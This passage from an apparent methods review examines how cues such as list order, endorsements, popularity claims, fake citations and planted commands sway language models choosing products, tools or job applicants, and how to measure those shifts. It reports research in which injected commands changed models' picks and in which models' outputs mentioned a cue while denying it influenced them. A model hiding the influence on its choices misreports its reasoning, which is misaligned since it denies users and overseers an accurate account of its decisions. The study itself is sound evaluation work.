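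An even split is a standard of fairness to providers. Always using the same one of five equally good tools does not harm the user, but it deprives the other four providers of business. Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this standard. A small model first filters out tools that cannot do the job, and the software then picks at random from the rest. In their tests, 99.6% of the tools that passed the filter were suitable, and the filter kept 88.6% of all suitable tools. This works well when the remaining tools are equally good, but if one were better than the others, a random draw would usually not pick it.

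### What a changed choice can establish

BiasRecBench can show that a cue led the model to choose the wrong option for the user, provided that the answer key is right. The tests with matched products and interchangeable tools support the narrower claim that something other than a known difference in quality decided the choice between similar options.

A very weak cue can decide a choice between equally good options. When Buecheler and colleagues gave GPT-4o two matched products at the same price, it chose the one with a line about a printed serial number nearly every time. It also chose a product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers every time, so the two cues looked equally strong. The researchers then raised the price of the cued product in steps. GPT-4o's preference for the serial number disappeared at a premium of about 2%, and its preference for the best-seller at about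 13%. Among six cue conditions in which the cued product was chosen at least 95% of the time at equal prices, the premium at which the preference disappeared ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

These premiums depend on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the cue. When matched products differed in price by 10% and there was no cue, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. A large premium for Nova Micro may therefore reflect only its low sensitivity to price.

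Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. The only direct test of ε used GPT-4o, which was already old when the benchmark appeared in 2026. A stronger model might detect one missing criterion as easily as GPT-4o detected two.

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five newer models on interchangeable tools, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning off or set to the minimum. In one comparison, two email tools were identical except that one could also send a copy to a second recipient. When the request did not ask for a copy, the models picked whichever tool was listed first 81% to 100% of the time. When it did, all five picked the tool that could send one in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

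Suitability did not always decide the choice. When the suitable tool called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", three of the models picked it in only 53.0% to 67.4% of trials. The new name suggests that the field needs an account number, not an email address. In a simpler comparison, the name no longer made models less likely to pick the tool once both tools described the field identically. The models may therefore have been responding to a sign that the tool might not work, rather than to a superficial feature.

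## Broken ties and overturned preferences

The models that picked whichever email tool came first, until the request made one tool better, were using list order to break a tie, which does the user no harm. A cue does harm when it makes a model choose an option it would otherwise rank lower. Counting changed choices does not distinguish between these two cases. List order is the clearest cue for studying the difference because position in a shuffled list carries no information about quality.

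### How often order decides

Recent models differ widely in their sensitivity to order. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Order made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemma 4 31B, but swapping the options changed the winner on nearly half of decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of items per run, with a median of 40%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect shrinks markedly with model size on multiple-choice questions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly picked options near the top as the list grew.

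A label such as "A" or "B" can affect a model's choice separately from the option's position. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) varied order and labels separately in similarity judgments by GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models chose the first option 63% of the time and the option labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time, according to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025). Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce either bias.

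Order matters most when options are close in value. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) presented pairs of investment portfolios to seven open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were equal by the model's own estimated preferences.

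*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets such answers as expressions of indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed as A. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Order changed the choice only near a tie, but GPT-4o may still have had a slight preference at $3,000 that the first position outweighed. Averaging over both orders also made the models' choices easier to predict from a single set of preferences. *Utility Engineering* treats this as strong evidence of indifference, but the same improvement would appear if order were overriding slight preferences.

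### Résumés and colors in every order

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, designed an experiment to distinguish broken ties from overturned preferences. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose the strongest résumé or the best color for a child's room. The options came in four tiers of quality, and the models compared only options from the same tier. Yin and colleagues picked options close enough that none always won. They showed each pair in both orders and each set of three in all six orders, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

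The table shows how often the models chose the first option of a pair at temperature 1.

| Task and model | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, GPT-4o mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colors, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colors, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Résumés, GPT-4o mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
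| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

All three models favored the first option in the best tier and the second in the worst, though they switched at different points. The larger Claude 4 Sonnet, tested only on colors, chose the first option 91% of the time in the best tier and 2% in the worst. With three résumés, GPT-4o mini chose the first 90% of the time in the best tier and the middle one 82% to 92% of the time in the other tiers.

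Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with an internal standard and exaggerate the difference, but they acknowledge that this does not explain a preference for the middle. The link with quality is better supported for résumés, which covered four professions, than for colors. Each model was tested on only one pair of colors per tier, so something else about those colors could explain the result.

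### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Choices vary little at temperature 0, so if researchers show options X and Y equally often in each order, X's share of the choices will be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. A share of 50% usually means that the model chose by position every time. Yin and colleagues then raise the temperature to see whether a preference appears.

| Class of preference | X's share at temperature 0 | X's share at temperature 1 |
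|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 100%, or about 0% if the model prefers Y | Not needed |
| Fragile | About 50% | Reliably above or below 50% |
| Indifferent | About 50% | About 50% |

Their worked example shows how noise can reveal a preference. Suppose X is worth 5.1 to the model, Y is worth 5, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, X wins 5.3 to 5 when it comes first and loses 5.1 to 5.2 when it comes second. The first option always wins, as it would if X and Y were worth the same.

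Now add a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to X's lead, with every value equally likely. If the lead before noise is *d*, and *d* is also between −0.4 and 0.4, X wins with probability

½ + *d* / 0.8.

When X is first, its lead is 0.3 and it wins 87.5% of the time. When X is second, its lead is −0.1 and it wins 37.5% of the time. Its overall share of wins is 62.5%, which shows the preference for X.

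To look for preferences hidden by order, Yin and colleagues ran each of the 12 color pairs 600 times at temperature 1. They found such a preference in eight pairs, where one color won significantly more often. Most of these preferences were slight, with the favored color winning 54% to 56% of the time in five pairs and 61%, 64% and 65% in the other three. Five of the 12 résumé comparisons also showed a significant preference. Yin and colleagues conclude that order can lead a model to select a strictly inferior option, but "inferior" here means only that the model has a slight preference for the other option.

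The count of eight could be too high or too low. Only five of the color results would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. But the test also assumes that all 600 runs are equally random, although order made many of them predictable. GPT-4o mini chose the first of its best-tier colors 98% of the time, so chance could barely move the overall split. The 53–47 split for that pair did not count as significant, but it probably reflects a real preference.

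A 50–50 split at temperature 1 does not prove indifference either. If coming first added 0.6 in the worked example, the first option would lead by at least 0.5, too much for noise of up to 0.4 to reverse. X would win only when it came first, which is exactly half the time, despite being better. Something similar probably happened with GPT-4o mini's best-tier résumés. The model chose the first one in all 192 original runs at temperature 1, and the later test of 600 runs gave an even split.

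### Temperature as neutral noise

The method assumes that a higher temperature adds noise without favoring either option. Buchanan and Foster prove this for single-token answers. Sampling at temperature *τ* is equivalent to adding *τ* times a random number to the model's score for each possible answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. The random numbers all come from the same distribution, so the noise favors none of the answers.

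Noise of this kind also preserves the direction of the preference. Let *g* be X's lead in log-odds at temperature 1 without any position effect, and let *b* be the log-odds that an option gains by coming first. X's log-odds are *g* + *b* when it is first and *g* − *b* when it is second. If *σ* converts log-odds to a probability, X wins more than half the time overall when

*σ*(*g* + *b*) + *σ*(*g* − *b*) > 1.

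This is true exactly when *g* is above zero, however large *b* is.

The size of X's share is less informative. With *g* = 1, X wins 73% of the time if position has no effect, but only 51% if *b* = 5. An 80% share indicates a stronger preference than a 60% share, as Yin and colleagues propose, only if order affects the two pairs about equally, and their own results show that order effects can vary a lot. Averaging X's log-odds over the two orders, instead of its shares, gives *g* = 1 whether *b* is 0 or 5. Statistical models with a position term use the same idea.

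Experiments with temperature mostly support the assumption. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated their country comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B at five lower temperatures, the rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of at least 0.976. *Utility Engineering* reports correlations above 0.99 between preferences at different temperatures for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Blankenstein and colleagues found that a higher temperature weakened GPT-3.5's strongest preferences among tools but left the overall pattern similar. These results describe whole sets of preferences, many of them clear, so they are weaker evidence about the near-ties that Yin's method is meant for.

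The assumption is also less secure for reasoning models. Temperature affects every step of their written reasoning, so raising it may change which considerations come up as well as the final pick. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers cannot set the temperature for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They can still run both orders many times at the provider's setting, but they cannot check what these models do at temperature 0.

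A model may not have a single preference to recover, either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often explained contradictory choices better than one ranking with noise. A 62.5% share for X could then mean that the model ranks X first in 62.5% of runs and uses the opposite ranking in the rest.

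### When the hidden preference is another bias

Swapping the order of the options removes only the effects of order. The effects of anything that moves with an option remain, whether or not it is relevant. Yin and colleagues also compared male and female applicants, assigning each résumé to both equally often. Among second-tier résumés, GPT-4o mini chose the first applicant 40.6% of the time if that applicant was a woman and 6.2% if a man. Across both orders, it chose the woman 67% of the time. The temperature method would classify this gender bias as a fragile preference.

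Names had a similar effect. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though the researchers swapped the résumés between the names. Their test for hidden résumé preferences therefore used two names that had shown little bias, and again swapped the résumés between them.

The color test can't have such a control because the model sees only the color's name, so a preference for "hot pink" over "burgundy" might be about the color or only about the words. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, had 42 models choose between everyday words with no correct answer. With both orders counted equally, the models chose the first word 67.5% of the time, but they also chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time. Word frequency explained only about 5% of the variation in these preferences. A preference can therefore be very consistent even when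 neither option is better.

Position alone can create an apparent preference. Suppose X and Y are both worth 5, but coming first adds 0.3 to X and 0.1 to Y. With the same noise as before, X wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second. These rates match the worked example, yet the model does not prefer X. Unequal bonuses are plausible because coming first helped the good options in Yin's experiment and hurt the poor ones. Swapping the order cannot rule them out, because any list shown to the model has an order.

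### Endorsements and popularity claims

An endorsement can be left out, unlike an option's position in a list. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) provides a suitable model from economics, in which each option has a basic utility *u* and gains a boost *v* when it carries a label such as an endorsement. Researchers can then compare choices when neither option, only one, or both have the endorsement.

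The table applies the noise from the worked example to two explanations. Under the first, X is worth 5.1 and Y 5, and an endorsement adds 0.2 to either. Under the second, both are worth 5, and an endorsement adds 0.3 to X but 0.1 to Y. The figures are X's share of the choices, assuming the researchers have removed any effect of position.

| Endorsed option | X is slightly better | X and Y are equal |
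|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| X only | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Y only | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Both | 62.5% | 75.0% |

Moving the endorsement from X to Y gives the same results whether the endorsement breaks a tie or overturns a preference. Only the conditions in which neither option or both options have the endorsement show whether the model already preferred X. The shopping experiments with products matched on price and rating included a condition without a cue, but not one with the same cue on both products.

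The three classes carry over to this test. The preference for X is robust if the model chooses X at temperature 0 even when only Y is endorsed. If the model always chooses the endorsed option at temperature 0, the class depends on its choices at temperature 1 when neither option is endorsed. The preference is fragile if the model then chooses X more than half the time. If it chooses X and Y equally often, the endorsement was probably breaking a tie.

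Cheung and Masatlioglu assume that a label never makes an option less attractive. Suppose a model picks Moreau although Lind has the CEO's recommendation. Under this assumption, the model should still pick Moreau when the recommendation is removed. If it switches to Lind, it was probably counting the recommendation against Lind, so the experiment should treat the recommendation as a penalty instead of a boost.

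Tests of popularity claims also need to control for list order, because shops often list popular products first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment where popularity determined an option's place in the list, so a preference for early positions could explain part of the apparent effect of popularity. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing every placement of the claim in both orders, which makes eight prompts for each pair of options. Even then, a model that reverses a slight preference after seeing a popularity claim is not necessarily biased, because sales can be evidence of quality.

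## Counting the shift and allowing for noise

An experiment on endorsements or popularity claims produces two lists of choices on the same tasks, one from the clean condition and one from the cued condition. Some ways of summarizing these lists hide whether the choices got better or worse. Some choices would also have changed without any cue, so researchers need to compare the number of changed choices with a baseline.

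### Five rates from 200 choices

One worked example is the quality-gap test by Tang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o picked an applicant for each of 200 jobs, with and without an endorsement of someone who met one fewer criterion than the best applicant. In the table, each published percentage is treated as a share of 200 choices.

| Rate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Picks of the best option without the cue | 85.0% (170 of 200) |
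| Cued accuracy | Picks of the best option with the cue | 73.5% (147 of 200) |
| Target rate | Picks of the target option, without and with the cue | 13.0% → 26.5% (26 → 53) |
| Robustness rate | Identical picks in both conditions | 86.5% (173 of 200) |
| Flip rate from correct | Best option abandoned, among tasks the model got right without the cue | 13.5% (23 of 170) |

The paper does not report the last rate, but it can be calculated from the others. A robustness rate of 86.5% means that 27 choices changed. The target gained 27 choices, so every change was towards the target. Of these, 23 came from the best option and four from the remaining applicants, whom GPT-4o never picked when the endorsement was present.

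Tang and colleagues call the share of cued cases in which the model picks the target the "bias success rate". This rate overstates the cue's effect, because GPT-4o picked the target in 26 of the 53 cases even without an endorsement.

Of GPT-4o's 30 wrong picks in the clean condition, 26 were the applicant who would later receive the endorsement. That is surprisingly many if the target was a random choice among the weaker options, as Tang and colleagues describe. With four weaker applicants per job, a random target should account for seven or eight of the 30. Either the targets were usually the strongest rivals or many jobs had fewer applicants. If the targets were usually the strongest rivals, endorsing a typical weaker applicant might change fewer choices.

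The rates also constrain one another, so readers can quickly check a published table for errors. The share of changed choices must be at least as large as the combined gains of the best option and the target. In the version of the test with a wider quality gap, the endorsement raised each by 0.5 points, for a total of 1 point, but the robustness rate implies that only 0.5% of choices changed, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

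### Equal robustness, opposite effects

The robustness rate counts changes without regard to their direction. In the main hiring test, a planted command raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 67.5% to 94.5%. The robustness rate was 71.0%, so 58 of 200 choices changed. The number of correct choices rose by 54, so at least 54 of the 58 changes replaced a wrong pick with the right one.

DeepSeek-R1 also had a robustness rate of 71.0% in that test when the cue was an unrelated remark. Its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, a loss of 58 correct choices, so all 58 changes were from right to wrong. The two results would tie in a ranking by robustness.

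The change in accuracy shows whether a cue did harm, and the change in the target rate shows whether it attracted the model. A study needs both measures because a cue that moves the model from one wrong option to another leaves accuracy unchanged, and a cue that pushes the model away from a wrong option can raise accuracy without improving its judgment.

### Cues that backfire

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can measure the direction of a shift by pointing the same cue at each option in turn. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to five model families. It compares a prompt without a cue to one with a cue favoring option A and one with the matching cue favoring option B. The cues include a user's stated preference, a survey result and an emotional appeal.

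Their measure, steerability, is the change in an option's log-odds when a cue favors it. A negative value means the cue made that option less likely. Suppose a model picks A half the time without a cue, 60% of the time with a cue for A, and 20% of the time with a cue for B. Steerability is then log 1.5 = 0.41 towards A and log 4 = 1.39 towards B. A test without cues would make this model look neutral, although it responds much more to a cue for B than to one for A.

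Such asymmetry was common in two tests, one about choosing which of two groups of people to save and the other using BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. Among conditions where the model had no detectable preference without a cue, the two directions differed significantly in 44.4% in the first test and 39.3% in the second.

Backfiring was less common. It accounted for 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue task and 10.5% in BBQ, but only 0.2% in a set of everyday dilemmas. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 usually saved six old people over five young ones when the prompt had no cue. It saved the young in five of eight trials when a cue favored them, and in six of eight when a cue favored the old. In both the rescue task and BBQ, about three-quarters of the significant effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires.

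Asking the model is a poor way to find the direction of the shift. Blandfort and colleagues followed up a sample of significant backfires and found that in 78% of them, the model's output mentioned the cue but included a denial that it had affected the choice.

### Clean scores that differ by 34 points

A cue's effect is the difference from the clean condition, so the uneven clean scores in Tang and colleagues' hiring task need an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro's clean scores range from 56.5% to 91.0%, depending on which cue the researchers were testing.

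Randomness in the model's answers cannot explain this. When the researchers changed only the target's position in the list, 97.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's picks stayed the same, so its choices must be fairly stable from run to run. The sampling of tasks cannot explain it either, because two random sets of 200 tasks would typically give scores within about 8 points of each other.

The results for smaller models suggest an answer. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for the six hiring cues the researchers tested on all five models.

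| Cue in that row | How the researchers added it | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek 14B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier description | Rewrite | 90.5 | 82.8 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Famous university and employer | Rewrite | 87.0 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 62.0 |
| Endorsement | Rewrite | 83.5 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 71.3 | 62.0 |
| Urgency | Fixed phrase | 76.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
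| Hidden command | Fixed phrase | 67.5 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 52.0 |
| Unrelated remark | Fixed phrase | 56.5 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 56.0 | 42.7 |

In all five models, all three clean scores for rewritten cues are higher than all three for fixed phrases, which would not happen by chance. The most likely explanation is that the researchers built separate sets of tasks for different cues and that the sets for fixed phrases were harder. DeepSeek 14B's scores suggest that at least one cue had its own set, because 82.81% for wordier descriptions corresponds to 106 of 128 tasks, while 81.33% for endorsements corresponds to 122 of 150.

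The other three models in the main experiment each have the same clean score for six of the seven cues, such as 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a higher one for the seventh, wordier descriptions. Tang and colleagues apparently used one clean run per model for all six cues. This saves money, but an unlucky clean run would distort all six comparisons.

A drop within one row is still informative if both conditions used the same tasks. Comparing drops between rows is much less reliable, because the tasks may differ in difficulty and the same bias can produce different drops when the clean scores differ. Gemini 3 Pro's gain under the planted command may be due more to whatever lowered its clean score than to the command, since its cued score is close to its best clean scores.

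### Running the same prompt again

Researchers compare a cue's effect with the changes produced by rerunning the same prompt, rewording it, and stating the cue's claim without its supposed source. Rerunning is the simplest comparison. Ye and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same on a rerun, which they called the consistency rate (*CR*). They published it beside the robustness rate (*RR*) but did not subtract one from the other.

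Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do subtract them. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change on a rerun:

excess = (1 − *RR*) − (1 − *CR*) = *CR* − *RR*.

The table applies this formula to the fake citations in the older study by Ye and colleagues. All figures are in percentage points.

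| Judge | Changed with the citation | Changed on a rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8 | 9.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 22.1 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed more verdicts than Claude 3.5, but nearly all of its changes could be noise. The citation test used 150 questions and the consistency rate comes from a set of 439, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

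The excess has a blind spot where a judge is undecided. Suppose a judge prefers answer X with probability *p* without the cue and *r* with it. Two clean runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and a clean and a cued run agree with probability *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Subtracting the second from the first gives

excess = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *r*).

If the cue lowers the probability from 90% to 60%, the excess is 24 points, less than the true shift of 30. If the judge starts at 50%, the excess is always zero, even if the cue raises the probability to 100% and doubles the target rate. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can understate bias, but they consider the error small for their judges, most of which repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time. For noisier models, or for options of equal quality, the change in the target rate is a safer measure.

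Noise also inflates the flip rate from correct, because some right answers are lucky and will often be wrong on the next run. If GPT-4o had an 85% chance of finding the best applicant for every job, a plain rerun would turn about 15% of its right answers into wrong ones, more than the 13.5% measured with the endorsement. But the rerun would also correct about 25 of its 30 wrong answers, and none were corrected with the endorsement, so noise can't be the main cause of the changes.

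Blandfort and colleagues reran their whole clean condition for the same purpose. The share of choices going to a given option changed by 1.1 to 2.5 points between the two runs, compared with average shifts of 12.3 to 17.7 points under the cues.

### Rewording instead of rerunning

A cue always changes the text of a prompt, and language models respond even to harmless changes in wording. A rerun uses the same text, so measuring this response requires a paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues show why this matters with 919 medical exam questions on which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence, which altered about the same share of the text, changed 14.1%.

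They then revisited a benchmark on which models' medical advice had been reported to be sensitive to gender and writing style. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of doubt such as "maybe", or added colorful language such as exclamations. The four edits, three questions and two Llama models give 24 combinations.

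In 14 of the 24 cases, the edit changed the answers significantly more than repeated sampling of the original prompt did. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline, both for colorful language in the smaller model. Across all five measures of change, 5 of the 120 tests against paraphrases were significant after correction for multiple testing.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a baseline that removes 12 of 14 effects is too strict. They swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than with paraphrases, so the method can detect a large effect. It may miss small ones, because 100 descriptions give little statistical power.

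Most of the 12 lost effects also came from edits that are hard to match with a paraphrase of the same size. Ten involved expressions of doubt or colorful language, which typically altered more than half as many tokens as the original contained. For edits that altered more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended size. Such heavy paraphrasing may also shift the emphasis of a medical history, and would then no longer be a harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues accept that this could make their tests too conservative.

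Matching the amount of rewording matters because more rewording can change more answers. As paraphrases went from altering 5% of the tokens to altering 60%, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. But edits that alter the same amount of text may differ in strength. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had a person rate how far each of 96 edited questions should shift the answer. Two automatic measures of textual change had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.10 and 0.07). The researchers did not test the share of altered tokens, but that measure does not account for meaning either.

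A model can also be biased even if swapping gender changes no more answers than paraphrasing does. Paraphrases should push answers in no particular direction, whereas a gender bias would push them mostly one way. To test for such a push, Yang and colleagues used 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and regressed the change in the log-odds of "professor" on the direction of the gender swap. In Qwen3 32B, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds by about 0.49, a highly significant effect. Yet the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model's log-odds varied so widely that a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer.

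The equivalent test for the CEO's line in Lind's file would reword about as much of the file's text as the line adds. Researchers would still need to record which way the choices changed, since only the endorsement should pull them towards Lind.

### The claim without the speaker

An endorsement combines a claim that an option is the best with a source, such as the CEO, and either could change the model's choice. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, for example, the wrong answer always came from friends, experts or other models, so the experiment could not show how the answer would have affected the model's choice without a source.

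*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) added the missing condition. Hu and Qu gave six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, then inserted a block of text and asked again. They always took the model's most probable answer, so sampling noise could not affect the results. The block was usually six lines asserting the same wrong answer, the one the model had ranked as the most likely alternative. The table shows how often models changed an answer that was right the first time.

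| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An assertion of an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Six named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the 69-point difference between the expert panel and the request to double-check remains with a bare assertion and no experts. The panel adds 12.9 points to the effect of the bare assertion, and the increase appears in all six models. Someone who tested only the panel and the request to double-check would attribute all 69 points to deference. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options and let two of the models answer freely, the bare assertion still changed 75.4% of right answers and the panel added only 2.1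 points.

They call the effect of the bare assertion a "speaker-free floor" and recommend reporting it separately from what the source adds. The word "floor" is questionable, since the rate fell below it when the lines were labelled with numbered people. "Speaker-free" may not be accurate either, because a model could take a bare "The answer is B" as the user's own statement or as an official answer. In a separate test on two models, the bare assertion changed 97.0% of right answers, and it still changed 52.0% when a preface described the text as an unrelated random string. The models evidently gave the unlabelled text some credibility, since the preface reduced its effect.

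Some of the 66.5% may come from the added lines disrupting the models, rather than from the answer those lines asserted. When the six unattributed lines asserted the *right* answer, these small models still abandoned it in 25.7% of the cases where they had already given it, compared with 10.3% when they were asked to double-check.

In a smaller test on two of the models, repetition was not the main cause of the changed answers. A single unattributed line changed 91.6% of right answers, and six copies changed 74.7%. A line from one named speaker changed 51.3%, and lines from six different speakers changed 62.7%.

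An employer could run this control by replacing "recommended by the CEO" with "the strongest applicant". If both lines shifted the model's choices equally, the problem would be that any confident claim in an applicant's file sways the model, and training it to discount executives' recommendations would not help.

### Why tasks count and calls do not

Both conditions use the same tasks, so a test should compare each task with itself. This removes the variation between easy and hard jobs, which is unrelated to the endorsement. In the endorsement example, GPT-4o switched from the right applicant to a wrong one in 23 tasks and from a wrong applicant to the right one in none. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split as uneven as this would occur about once in 4 million experiments. With an unpaired test, which compares only the totals of 170 and 147 correct picks out of 200, the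 probability would be roughly 1 in 200.

More calls to the model cannot replace more tasks. If the employer runs the choice between Moreau and Lind 1,000 times, the result will be precise for Moreau and Lind and say almost nothing about other applicants. Suppose the cue's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 40. With *n* tasks and *k* runs per task, the standard error of the average effect is

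√(0.30² / *n* + 0.40² / (*nk*)).

Running 200 tasks once each gives an error of 3.5 points. Running 20 tasks ten times each uses the same number of calls but gives an error of 7.3 points. Even 1,000 runs of each of the 20 tasks would only reduce the error to 6.7 points, because the first term does not depend on *k*.

Several versions of one task are not independent evidence either. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of notes about an assistant's identity with 5,268 prompts, but these were 12 versions each of 439 questions, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions. If the cue has no effect, a cued prompt is equivalent to another rerun. To test for significance, they therefore shuffled which answer to each question counted as the rerun and which as cued, repeated this 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled excess was as large as the real one.

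### Fifteen judges under one catalogue

In that study, from October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues compared more judges than Ye and colleagues did. Seven are ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight are typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of the twelve tests in the same catalogue of biases and added three. They called a judge biased on a test only if the whole 95% interval for the excess was above 5 points.

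For questions based on user preferences, the table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same on a rerun. It also gives the average excess over the tests.

| Judge | Type | Same verdict on a rerun | Average excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Language model, 2024 | 95.9% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | Language model, 2024 | 95.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model, 2026 | 98.2% | 11.3 |
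| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model, 2026 | 97.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 90.7% | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 96.4% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Language model, 2026 | 91.1% | 8.6 |
| Kev 4B | Decision model | 100.0% | 13.4 |
| Clef | Decision model | 100.0% | 11.8 |
| Tev1 4B | Decision model | 100.0% | 11.7 |
| D1 | Decision model | 99.8% | 11.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | Decision model | 100.0% | 11.2 |
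| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 98.2% | 10.9 |
| Clef Flash | Decision model | 100.0% | 10.6 |
| Solar Decide | Decision model | 90.5% | 7.8 |

Every decision model was biased on at least three of the twelve tests, and Kev was biased on eight. The median decision model looks better than the median 2026 language model on eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but on only three by the excess. The results differ because decision models rarely change a verdict by chance, which improves their robustness rate.

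The excess may slightly understate bias in noisy models. Cues mostly flip close calls, and a noisy model sometimes flips those even without a cue. Excluding two tests, decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, and 3% of those above 90%. Solar Decide, the noisiest model, has the lowest average excess, but its intervals were so wide that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive.

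Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Swapping the two answers produced excesses of 37 and 21 points in the older language models but at most 6 in the newer ones. Emotional tone and fake citations affected the newer models as much as the older ones, and GPT-4o had a lower average excess than four of the five 2026 models.

Ye and colleagues attached fake citations only to the worse answer, while Lukassen and colleagues also tested them on the better one. The median decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better answer. These models tended to choose against the cited answer, so testing citations only on the worse answer would have made a bias look like good judgment. The tendency may be partly justified, since the citations were invented and some were implausible.

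Notes that gave an assistant an identity, such as "refugee", had a median excess of 3 points over reruns in the decision models. This looks like a small effect of identity, but a neutral note calling the assistant a software engineer had an excess of 4, so the effect seems to come from adding any note.

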